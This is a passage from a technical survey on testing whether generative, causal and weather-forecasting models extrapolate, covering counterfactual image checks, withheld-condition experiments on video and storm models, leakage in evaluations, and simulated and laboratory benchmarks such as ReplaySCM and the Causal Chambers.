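These results fit the theory, but the comparison picture is a poor approximation of a real person with wide-set eyes. Nobody intervened on a real face, and stretching a photograph widens the eyes as well as the distance between them. At the intermediate layer, the behaviour that the researchers consider good extrapolation therefore counts as an error in the comparison. At the finer layer, the growing difference shows that the network processes a stretched input less cleanly, but doesn't establish that it predicts real faces less well. The same paper turns hair pink, green or blue by altering weights in the last layer, and the only test of those changes is whether the pictures look right.

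### Latent variables with a causal graph

Developers can build a causal structure into the latent variables before training, instead of searching a trained network for mechanisms. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called DEAR. Many generators draw their latent variables independently, but in photographs of faces, smiling and an open mouth tend to occur together. The paper proves that when the real factors are causally related, training with independent latent variables can favour a model that mixes the factors up, even when labels for them are available. DEAR instead draws the latent variables from a structural causal model and passes them to a generator that produces the image.

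The researchers have to supply labels for at least about 100 of the pictures. They also have to supply a graph that contains every true causal link and possibly some extra ones, or at least an order in which causes come before effects. Training then estimates the strength of each link. To intervene, a user sets one latent variable, recalculates the variables that depend on it, and generates the picture.

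Shen and colleagues used drawings of a pendulum and a light source, whose angles determine the length and position of a shadow. When they changed the pendulum's angle in DEAR, the shadow changed too, but changing the shadow did not move the pendulum. In a VAE with independent latent variables, changing the shadow's length also moved the pendulum. DEAR also produced pictures absent from its training data, including bald women, women with beards, and shadows that violate the rule of projection.

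The evidence for these unseen interventions is a set of sample pictures. A program drew the pendulum training images, so the researchers could have used it to draw the correct image for each intervention and measured how much the model's image differed. The researchers also supplied the direction of the causal links, and a good fit to the photographs would not confirm it. The pictures do show that the generator follows its graph. Training also recovered the correct links for the pendulum when Shen and colleagues supplied only the causal order.

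### Checking a counterfactual image without the true one

A generator with a causal model over image attributes can also answer questions about a particular picture, such as what a patient's brain scan would look like if the fluid-filled ventricles were smaller. No scan exists to compare the answer with, so *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three checks from properties that hold in every structural causal model. F(x, p, p*) denotes the picture that a model returns given a picture x with attributes p and a request for attributes p*.

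- Composition: a request for the attributes that the picture already has should change nothing, so F(x, p, p) = x.
- Reversibility: changing the attributes and then changing them back should restore the picture, so F(F(x, p, p*), p*, p) = x.
- Effectiveness: the new picture should have the attributes p*. In practice, a classifier trained on real pictures has to judge this.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the checks on coloured handwritten digits. They included two deliberately useless models: one that always returns its input, and one that ignores the input and draws a random picture with the requested attributes. The first two result columns give the distance from the original picture, so lower is better.

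| Model | Composition | Reversibility after changing the digit | Correct digit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| VAE | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

Each useless model does well on some of the checks, so a single good score means little. Composition measures how much of the original picture a model loses when asked to change nothing, and repeating the check reveals gradual losses. After ten such requests, the distance between the VAE's output and the original had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, almost as far as a random picture is from the original.

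Improving a model's result on one check can also worsen its result on another. In a larger VAE for faces, Monteiro and colleagues could choose how many of 42 groups of latent variables to carry over from the original picture. When they carried over all 42, the composition distance was 3.7 and the requested smile scored 0.85 out of 1. When they carried over only eight, the smile score rose to 0.93, but the composition distance worsened to 20.9.

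*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) used composition and effectiveness to compare an ordinary VAE, a VAE with several levels of latent variables, and a GAN. On brain scans, the error in the requested ventricle volume was 0.04 for the multi-level VAE, 0.20 for the ordinary VAE and 0.22 for the GAN. In one example that called for smaller ventricles, the ordinary VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them. Effectiveness catches failures like these well. The benchmark also measures realism and how little the rest of the image changes, neither of which requires a true counterfactual.

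It leaves out reversibility because some interventions can't be undone. If a model puts sunglasses on a face, for example, the new picture hides the eyes, and even a perfect model could not restore them from that picture alone. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition, on the grounds that it is ill-defined for diffusion models that amplify the effect of the requested attributes. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) does measure reversibility, after both one and three round trips, because small errors can accumulate.

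The reliability of effectiveness scores depends on the classifier used to measure them. In another experiment, Monteiro and colleagues made colour depend on the digit in the training data, so that many combinations never occurred. When they used the VAE to change only the digit, its colour error was 10.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 after training on independent colours. They could measure this because they had trained their classifiers on data with independent colours, which a hospital with one biased collection of scans would not have. A classifier that partly recognises digits by colour may report the intended digit even when the model has changed the colour and barely altered the shape. When about 1% of the digits had random colours, classifiers trained on the biased data identified 90.7% of digits correctly, down from 99.2%. Resampling the data to make colour and digit independent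 raised this to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores.

### Passing every check with a wrong answer

Even with a perfect classifier, a model can pass all three checks and give the wrong counterfactual. Suppose that every digit leans left and right equally often and by the same amounts. One model preserves the lean whenever it changes a digit. A second preserves it between two odd or two even digits but mirrors it between an odd and an even digit. Both models generate the same distribution of pictures. Both also return the original when nothing changes, restore it when a digit is changed and then changed back, and produce the requested digit. But when a left-leaning 3 is changed to an 8, the first model draws an 8 that leans left and the second draws one that leans right.

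*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this for effectiveness. If two methods use the same causal model for the attributes and both deliver the requested attributes exactly, they get the same score on every metric based on those attributes. A difference in effectiveness therefore shows how far each method falls short of the request, but it does not show which one has preserved the right features of the original.

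Vishnubhatla and colleagues' own method shows that composition can be just as uninformative. It uses a flow model, which turns noise into a picture through many small movements that depend on the requested attributes. Most methods first run these movements backwards to recover the noise behind the original picture, which is meant to serve as the abduction step. They then run the movements forwards with the new attributes. Vishnubhatla and colleagues' method starts from the picture and applies only the difference between the movements for the new and old attributes. If the attributes are the same, the difference is zero and the picture's latent code is unchanged. The method therefore satisfies composition by construction, without inferring any noise.

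Stronger assumptions can rule out some of the wrong answers. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives conditions under which counterfactual pictures are identifiable. Apart from technical requirements, there must be no hidden common causes, and the mechanism must turn noise into pictures with the least total squared movement. Such a mechanism preserves a kind of rank order, which excludes the model that mirrors the lean. To find out whether real handwriting preserves that order, a tester would need evidence about how people write that the three checks don't provide.

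## Withholding values, gaps and combinations from training

Checks on counterfactual images can miss errors because nobody has the correct image for comparison. Testers can avoid this by collecting outcomes under many conditions, training the model on data from only some of those conditions, and comparing its predictions for the rest with the recorded outcomes. This works only if the withheld information does not reach the model in some other way.

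### Speeds outside the training range

Kang and colleagues designed their study of video generators this way. Besides the ball crossing the screen at constant speed, they simulated two balls colliding without losing energy and a thrown ball falling under gravity. In the training videos, speeds ran from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The held-back videos had speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, or both. For each kind of motion, they trained diffusion models from scratch with 22, 90 and 310 million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos.

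Each video's score was its velocity error, the absolute difference between the speed measured from the generated pixels and the speed in the simulator, averaged over balls and frames. Even a true video has an error of 0.010, because locating a ball by its pixels is slightly inexact. For the ball at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an almost perfect error of 0.012 on familiar speeds and sizes, but an error of 0.427 on unfamiliar ones.

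For comparison, a model that slowed every fast ball to 4 would be wrong by 1.25 on average if speeds were spread evenly between 4.5 and 6. The 0.427 error is smaller, but it also covers videos in which only the ball's size is unfamiliar, so it doesn't measure how badly the model handles the fastest balls.

Larger models and more data helped only with familiar conditions, where the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012. On unfamiliar conditions, the 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of videos grew, with no clear trend. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. For the collision videos, giving the model the balls' starting states as numbers or as a written description did not help either, and the written description made the errors on unfamiliar conditions considerably larger.

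Extra videos from the same range could not have shown what happens under unfamiliar conditions. A larger network's built-in tendencies might still have led it to continue the pattern correctly, but these networks did not.

### Gaps inside the range

Kang and colleagues also removed speeds from the middle of the range. With training speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the model often sped up or slowed down a ball of intermediate speed until its motion resembled the training videos. The model got most of the missing speeds right when the researchers narrowed the gap, and putting back a small band of speeds in the middle of the gap also helped. Every training set in this series had 200,000 videos, so the improvement came from which speeds the videos covered, not the number of videos.

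In the collision videos, each case has two starting speeds, one per ball, and can be plotted as a point on a plane. Kang and colleagues withheld square regions of this plane from training. Errors stayed small when a missing square lay inside the convex hull of the training points, the region a rubber band stretched around them would enclose, and they report that this held even for very large squares. Errors were large outside the hull.

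A model can still fail inside the hull of its training speeds, as the single-ball model did in the gap between 1.25 and 3.75. One difference in the two-ball test is that when training points surround a missing square, each ball's speed still occurs in training, paired with different speeds of the other ball. Only the pairing is new, whereas in the single-ball test the speed itself is new.

### New combinations of objects

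Kang and colleagues tested new combinations directly, using a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each video contains a red ball and four of eight types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. They held back ten and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination. They chose the set of six so that every pair of object types appeared together at least once.

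The objects were too irregular and too similar in colour for their speeds to be measured reliably, so ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics. The table gives the share of the 456-million-parameter model's videos that they considered implausible.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
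| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Model size mattered here too. The 90-million-parameter model, trained on 60 combinations, produced implausible videos for 24% of the new ones.

Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations for the improvement. That is plausible, but the number of videos also rose tenfold, and a cleaner test would hold the total constant, as they did in the gap experiments. The test also gets easier as the training set grows. Swapping one object type in a test combination can produce 16 others. With 60 combinations in training, at most nine of those 16 are also held back, so every test combination shares three of its four object types with at least seven training combinations. The judges also rated plausibility without checking whether the video matched the simulation, and some plausible videos ended differently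 from the true ones.

Smaller experiments showed that the model could combine whole events. In one, half of the training videos showed a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The model correctly generated both objects moving at once. It could also generate a collision followed by a bounce after seeing the two events only separately. But when the red ball never appeared in the bounce videos, the ball sometimes vanished after colliding.

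### Which training case the model imitates

The vanishing ball suggests that the model matches its input to a similar training video and continues as that video did. To test for this case-based generalisation, Kang and colleagues trained one model on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and a second on the same videos plus their mirror images. They then gave both models three frames of a slower ball moving right. The first model tended to speed the ball up. The second occasionally made it reverse and move left, although no ball changed direction in the training videos.

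The researchers suggest that the mirrored videos were the closest match for the slow balls, but they were not the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest ball moving right in training and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. If the model was matching the slow balls to training videos, it must have used some other measure of similarity, perhaps one based on pixels.

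Another experiment identified which features take priority in the matching. Suppose that all training videos show either red balls or blue squares. Given three frames of a blue ball, the model could continue with a ball, as it should, or with a blue square, as in the training videos that match its colour. It turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test videos. Kang and colleagues ran such contests for every pair of four features and obtained this ranking:

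colour > size > velocity > shape

When colour conflicted with size, for example, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases. Those tests used only extreme sizes. Over a continuous range, the model usually combined colour and size with only slight shifts, and it handled most new pairings of size and velocity well. The drift disappeared in a control experiment with only red balls, so the conflict between features had caused it. Changing the VAE that compresses the videos did not alter the ranking.

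The ranking may reflect how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball changes all of its pixels, while turning it into a square changes only those near the edge. Kang and colleagues tested this with balls and rings, since turning one into the other changes many pixels. Colour no longer clearly took priority, and a red ring became either a red ball or a blue ring.

In these contests, unlike in the speed tests, the training data don't determine which rule is correct. If all balls are red and all squares are blue, the rule "objects keep their shape" fits the videos perfectly, but so does "blue objects are square". The contests therefore show which rule the network follows when both fit equally well, but they don't show that it learned the videos badly.

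### Removing the strongest storms from weather data

Weather records allow a similar experiment with real data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones. FourCastNet is a deterministic forecaster, not a generative model. It takes the state of the atmosphere and returns a single prediction for six hours later. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

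Cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and the strongest have the lowest air pressure at their centre. The researchers removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which excludes roughly Categories 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the samples, so they also trained a control version that left out a quarter chosen at random from the samples without strong storms. They trained two further versions, one lacking strong storms only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested all of them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

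| Strong storms missing from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Storms intensify, but somewhat too little |
| None (random quarter of other samples removed) | About the same |
| All | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Those in one ocean basin | In that basin, pressure falls well below 970 hPa for many storms |

The control version shows that the smaller training set did not cause the failure. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the version without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet this version tracked the storms' paths about as well as the full version did. Its average skill on global weather was also similar, so a developer who looked only at average scores would not have noticed the problem.

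For a storm in the withheld basin, the training data include the location and the intensity separately but not together. The model's partial success on such storms is therefore combinatorial generalisation. The versions with one basin removed still did worse than the full version, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

The experiment also shows that checking the range of each variable separately is not enough to decide whether a condition is new. The training data for the version without strong tropical storms still included pressures far below 988 hPa from storms at higher latitudes, but those storms work differently, with a different relationship between pressure and wind, and including them did not help. Nobody has established that weaker tropical storms contain enough information to determine how a Category 5 storm develops, so the failure may be due as much to the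 data as to the network.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translocation, which is learning from similar events elsewhere, from extrapolation from weaker events. In the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, rainfall around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the training data was 33. Two deterministic models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, stayed below 33. The training data also included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so the first two forecasts may not have required extrapolation. The researchers found evidence of translocation and none of extrapolation, although they did not retrain the models from scratch without those storms.

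### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather also provides withheld conditions, because every record lies outside the range previously seen at that place. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the calendar month, based on data from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counted per location and time. They compared the deterministic models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

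The AI models mostly beat HRES on average weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models underpredicted heat records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. The researchers interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

Part of the shortfall may also come from training on squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the record is 41. The model would forecast 40, below the record, even if it had learned the correct probabilities. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it may forecast 42. But averaging alone doesn't explain why HRES was more accurate on record days. If a forecast were picked at random from 38 and 42, then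 on days that reached 42 it would also be 2 degrees too low on average, and its mean squared error would be 8 instead of 4.

If a tester scores only the days on which a record fell, a model that always forecasts extreme heat is not penalised for its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader comparison that also involved Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the earlier study, found that HRES tended to do better when only observed records counted. Deterministic AI models generally did better on scores that emphasise extremes but also count false alarms. The AI models forecast too few records, and HRES produced more false alarms. The differences came mainly from systematic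 errors in the forecast values, and less from how well the models distinguished record days from others.

Generative models avoid the averaging problem because they produce many possible forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, tested two of them on land temperatures in 2022. One was an operational version of GenCast, a diffusion model. The other, FGN, turns random perturbations into different forecasts and is trained on a one-variable counterpart of the energy score. They compared both with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts.

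The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For forecasts three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score for heat records was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and FGN's was 24% better. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN.

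This is strong evidence that generative models can be useful for unprecedented heat, but weaker evidence that they extrapolate. Neither model was trained with hot events removed, and record heat in one place may be ordinary in another. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest removing extreme events and retraining as one way to investigate.

Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds. Their winds resembled those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, even though both models had been further trained on ECMWF's operational data. The cause may therefore be the training data rather than an inability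 to generate strong storms. A newer system, WeatherNext Cyclones, is trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as other data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models. Since its training data includes strong storms, this result doesn't contradict the removal experiment.

### Warmer climates

A warmer climate changes the whole environment, not just the extremes. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) describes an experiment from 2024 with three deterministic weather models. Their forecasts tended to be too warm for the climate of 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for a projected 2049 climate, as if pulled towards the climate of their training data.

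*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI climate models from six groups, including generative models such as ArchesWeatherGen and the diffusion model cBottle. The models trained on data from 1979 to 2014, then simulated the following decade and a world with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer everywhere. They reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional climate model, but some underestimated past warming, and the models' predictions diverged in the warmer tests. Some of the models must therefore be wrong, but no observations of such a world exist to identify which. Physics-based models can only indicate which responses are plausible.

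Testers can get a ground truth by training and testing models on simulated climates. *Technical Report* (2025) did this with a diffusion model trained on simulations from several physics-based climate models. The diffusion model reproduced the temperature patterns of a held-back projection for 2070–2080. However, it could have learned the link between emissions and warming from the other climate models' simulations in its training data. The held-back projection is therefore closer to a new combination of familiar factors than to a climate beyond the training range.

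Another approach is to impose the warming. *WIND* (2026) holds a diffusion model's global mean temperature at a higher value while the model generates weather, because AI models otherwise drift back to their training climate. This can test how local weather responds to a given amount of warming, but not whether the model would sustain the warming by itself.

### How withheld information gets back in

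Near-copies are the simplest form of leakage. The atmosphere changes little in six hours, so randomly splitting weather samples between training and testing would give almost every test sample a close neighbour in training. Holding back whole years avoids most of this. Sun and colleagues faced a related problem in their cyclone experiment. One stage of training trained FourCastNet to predict two steps ahead, so a sample from before a storm became strong could still have the strong storm as its target. They therefore also removed the two samples preceding each strong-storm sample.

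Simulated data can also contain near-copies. If Kang and colleagues' 3 million constant-speed videos formed an even grid over speed and size, neighbouring speeds would be less than 0.002 apart, well below the measurement error of 0.010. A model could then score almost perfectly on familiar speeds by copying the nearest training video. The held-back speeds are more informative because they lie at least 0.2 from any training speed.

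Augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, can also create conditions that the tester meant to exclude. Mirroring a video of rightward motion adds leftward motion, and cropping and enlarging a video adds larger and faster balls. Testers should therefore apply their exclusion rule to the examples the network receives after augmentation.

Pretraining on other data is harder to control. Kang and colleagues didn't pretrain their diffusion models. They did use a pretrained VAE, but checked that compressing and restoring a video with it barely changed the measured speeds. They also fine-tuned a pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, on the ball videos. Its errors were 0.05 on familiar conditions and 0.91 on unfamiliar ones. Possible leakage from pretraining makes a success hard to interpret, but it would normally improve the score, so it doesn't explain this failure.

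Sun and colleagues could not start from the published version of FourCastNet because its training data included the strong storms. They instead trained all 25 models from random weights, which took about seven days on four processors per model. Testers who do not retrain a model can use events from after its training period, as Chalumeau and colleagues did. If the test uses record-breaking events, the historical maximum should cover every year used in training, including later fine-tuning. Otherwise the model may have already seen a value above the supposed record.

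An input can reveal withheld information indirectly. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide levels from the inputs because the levels rise steadily, so a network can infer the date from them and memorise when particular events happened, such as a strong El Niño. Such a model could reproduce past decades convincingly without having learned how the atmosphere responds to the ocean.

The data used for scoring can also favour a model. Wessel and colleagues found that a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when they scored both against ERA5, but came last when they used ECMWF's operational data instead. The two datasets contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against weather station observations, which are a more independent check, the operational versions of GenCast and FGN still beat the physics-based ensemble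 on records, but by a smaller margin.

Some scoring methods use the held-back outcomes to adjust the forecasts before scoring them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that deterministic AI models were usually more informative about extremes than a physics-based model after recalibration, which converts each forecast into a probability distribution. Biegert and colleagues explain that this recalibration is fitted to the test outcomes, so the scores measure how good the forecasts could have been rather than how good they were when issued.

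### Choosing a model without the test condition

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the best. If they choose by the score on the withheld condition, that condition becomes part of development even though the training set contains no examples of it. For example, Kang and colleagues' 90-million-parameter model had three errors on unfamiliar conditions that varied without a clear pattern. Reporting only the lowest, 0.328, would have made the model look 24% better than the worst run.

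A separate validation set is the usual way to avoid tuning a model directly on the test data. For example, one entry in Henn and colleagues' comparison was trained on 1979 to 2008 and validated on 2009 to 2014, leaving 2015 to 2024 for testing. But validation under familiar conditions may not identify the model that extrapolates best. The versions of FourCastNet trained with and without strong storms had similar average skill, so ordinary validation would give little reason to prefer the one that can forecast a Category 5 storm.

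Developers can instead withhold a second set of conditions for choosing between designs. With the moving ball, they could train candidate designs on speeds of 1.5 to 3.5 and compare them at 1 to 1.2 and 3.8 to 4. After choosing a design, they would retrain it on the full range of 1 to 4 and test it once at 4.5 to 6. This assumes that a design that works slightly outside the training range will also work further out. That may be false, but a wrong choice would then lower the final score, not inflate it. Reporting every training run of the chosen design prevents one lucky run from being taken as the method's typical performance.

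## Known answers from simulated interventions and laboratory devices

Weather records cover only conditions that have occurred, so nobody can look up what would happen if the ocean were 4 degrees warmer. Researchers who build the system can impose any condition and record the result. They can write the system as a program, add simulated effects to real data, or assemble a physical device.

### A fully simulated test

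Take a system in which Z influences both X and Y:

Z = N₁

X = Z + N₂

Y = X + Z + N₃

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. A test of the intervention do(X = 2) has five steps:

1. Draw the system. Researchers usually draw many graphs and sets of coefficients at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice.
2. Run the equations, say 10,000 times, and train the model on the results.
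3. Replace the equation for X with X = 2 and leave the other two alone.
4. Run the changed system with fresh noise. Y is now 2 + Z + N₃, which has mean 2 and variance 2.
5. Have the model generate values of Y for the same intervention and compare the two sets of samples.

A model that has learned only which values occur together will generate values of Y with mean 3 and variance 1.5, because a high X usually comes with a high Z. Sampling error can't explain the difference from the true outcomes, since the average of 10,000 true outcomes is typically off by only about 0.014. Reusing the noise from step 2 in step 4 would also give exact counterfactuals.

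The tester also decides what the model can observe. The training data determine the answer if they include Z and the model is given that Z comes first, but not if they leave out Z, as the clinic's records left out age.

*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) used this kind of control to test four time-series models. These models take past data and a planned path for one variable, such as a price, and forecast another. In one simulation, X had no effect on Y, but both depended on Z. The models still predicted that raising X by one unit would raise Y by 0.44 to 0.72. When X had varied at random in the past data, they correctly predicted no effect.

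Bai also built pairs of systems in which X and Y had the same means, variances and correlation but X had different effects on Y. Without Z, the data aren't enough to tell which effect is right. When Bai supplied Z, including its future values, ordinary least-squares regression recovered the whole difference between the two effects. Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it and TiRex-2 recovered 34%, so neither model fully used the information it was given.

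### Scoring a causal model by running it

A model can also write down its version of the whole system, which a program can run under any intervention. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives language models 1,300 problems of this kind. Each problem contains tables of on/off variables, generated by hidden logical rules under several interventions. The language model must return a rule, such as "Y = not R", for each variable that has causes. The scoring program runs these rules under the training interventions and under withheld ones, then compares the results with the true tables. Two differently written rules count as the same if they behave identically.

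In the easier version, the problem includes an order in which causes come before effects. For each version, the table shows the share of 250 problems for which a system's rules reproduced every training table, and the share for which they also reproduced every withheld table.

| System | Order given: training | Order given: training and withheld | Order hidden: training | Order hidden: training and withheld |
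|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| Symbolic search program | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |

These language models date from early 2026 and had to answer without tools, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The search program's results are more useful for judging the test itself. The program nearly always found rules that fitted the training tables, but about 40% of those solutions failed on a withheld intervention. The training tables were often consistent with more than one set of rules. For example, the rules "A" and "A and B" give the same results unless A is on while B is off, and some tables never include that case.

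Batzoglou therefore added training interventions to 100 of the problems until the tables covered every input pattern the audit checked and ruled out every alternative the searches found. After that, any rules from a language model that reproduced all the training tables also reproduced all the withheld ones. In the remaining failures, the model did not find rules that fit the training tables. Hiding the order still made the problems harder.

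ReplaySCM also shows why scoring the causal graph isn't enough. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious causal links. But it got the complete set of links right in only 28% of problems, and one wrong link can spoil every prediction downstream.

### Real covariates with simulated effects

Random equations rarely produce data that resemble real patients. Semi-synthetic tests take the covariates (background characteristics such as age) from a real dataset and simulate the treatment's effect, so the tester still knows the right answer.

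de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2024), in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, use two populations, A for training and B for testing. The covariates have different distributions in A and B, but the rule that produces the outcome from the covariates and the treatment is the same. Normally, a tester who writes down such a rule has to work out the average effect in population B afterwards. Their method starts from the other end. The tester specifies the distribution of outcomes in B under each treatment, then uses a copula, a function that links the ranks of several variables without changing their individual distributions, to tie the outcomes to the covariates. The average effect in B is then known exactly.

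The tester applies the same rule to population A, trains the model there and uses it to estimate the average effect in B. The tester repeats this 200 times with new samples, then uses a t-test to check whether the average estimate differs from the true value. For models that generate whole distributions, the tester can instead compare the generated outcomes with the true distribution.

The researchers tried this on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of home visits, with 747 infants and 25 covariates. In population B, they multiplied one covariate by 1.5. An unbiased method should pass the t-test about 95% of the time. The best of six methods, a version of the generative method engression, passed in 24% of 50 trials, and a neural network called TARNet never passed. When treatment depended on the covariates instead of being random, no method passed in more than 8%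 of trials.

These pass rates may make the errors look larger than they are. With 200 estimates, an ordinary t-test can detect a bias of about 14% of the spread between single runs, which may be too small to matter in practice. The test's sensitivity could also explain why, in another of their experiments, two methods did worse on the test as the training set grew. The researchers suggest overfitting, but larger training sets also make the estimates less scattered, which lets the t-test detect a bias that was already there. They acknowledge that the test doesn't measure how badly a model fails, and suggest testing whether the error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

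The test can also miss serious errors because it checks only an average. Suppose a treatment adds 1 point for half of the infants and 3 points for the other half. A model that swaps the two groups gets the average of 2 right but is wrong about every infant. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues argue that such exact cancellation is rare. That's plausible, but a tester with a simulator can check the two groups separately.

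### Predicting untried pairs from a table

The term "synthetic interventions" refers to an estimator, not to simulated interventions. Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020) developed it in *Synthetic Interventions* to predict how a unit would respond to a treatment that only other units have received. It extends synthetic controls, which combine untreated units to estimate what a treated unit would have done without treatment (*General Causal Imputation via Synthetic Interventions*, 2024).

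Suppose a shop has offered a discount to customer groups P and Q but not to R. The numbers are average spending:

| Group | Full price, day 1 | Full price, day 2 | With discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Q | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| R | 18 | 12 | ? |

The estimator first finds weights that reproduce R from P and Q at full price. Here the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. Applying the same weights to the discount column gives 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 40 = 35, whereas the plain average of P and Q in that column is 27.5. With many groups and noisy data, the estimator keeps only the strongest patterns in the full-price data before fitting the weights.

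This works if the groups relate to each other in the same way with and without the discount, and if the full-price data contain enough variation. If P and Q had spent identical amounts at full price, many different weights would fit equally well but give different answers for the discount. Agarwal and colleagues provide a statistical test of the second condition, which checks whether the differences between groups under the treatment also show up without it.

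The researchers tested the estimator on an online retailer's experiment with 25 customer groups and four prices. The company had run all 100 combinations, so they could hide 50 and compare their predictions with the results. For the median group, the squared error was 1–2% of the error from averaging the groups that had received the same discount.

That makes the estimator a strong baseline for combinatorial generalisation. It needs no description of the groups or treatments, and it accounts for differences between groups. If a deep model beats the plain average but not this estimator, the result doesn't show that it learned more than a linear relation between groups. But the estimator can't be used for a treatment that no unit has received.

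### The wind tunnel and the light tunnel

The retailer's experiment had a known answer for every combination because the company had tested them all. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two laboratory devices that make such experiments quick to run. A computer sets the controls and takes the measurements, and it can collect millions of observations, or tens of thousands of images, in a day.

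| | Wind tunnel | Light tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Two fans, a hatch, barometers, a speaker and a microphone | A coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, light sensors and a camera |
| Examples of settings | Fan power, hatch position, barometer precision | Brightness of red, green and blue; polariser angles |
| Examples of measurements | Air pressure, fan speed, noise | Light intensity, electric current, images |
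| Numerical and categorical variables | 32, of which 21 can be set | 41, of which 32 can be set |

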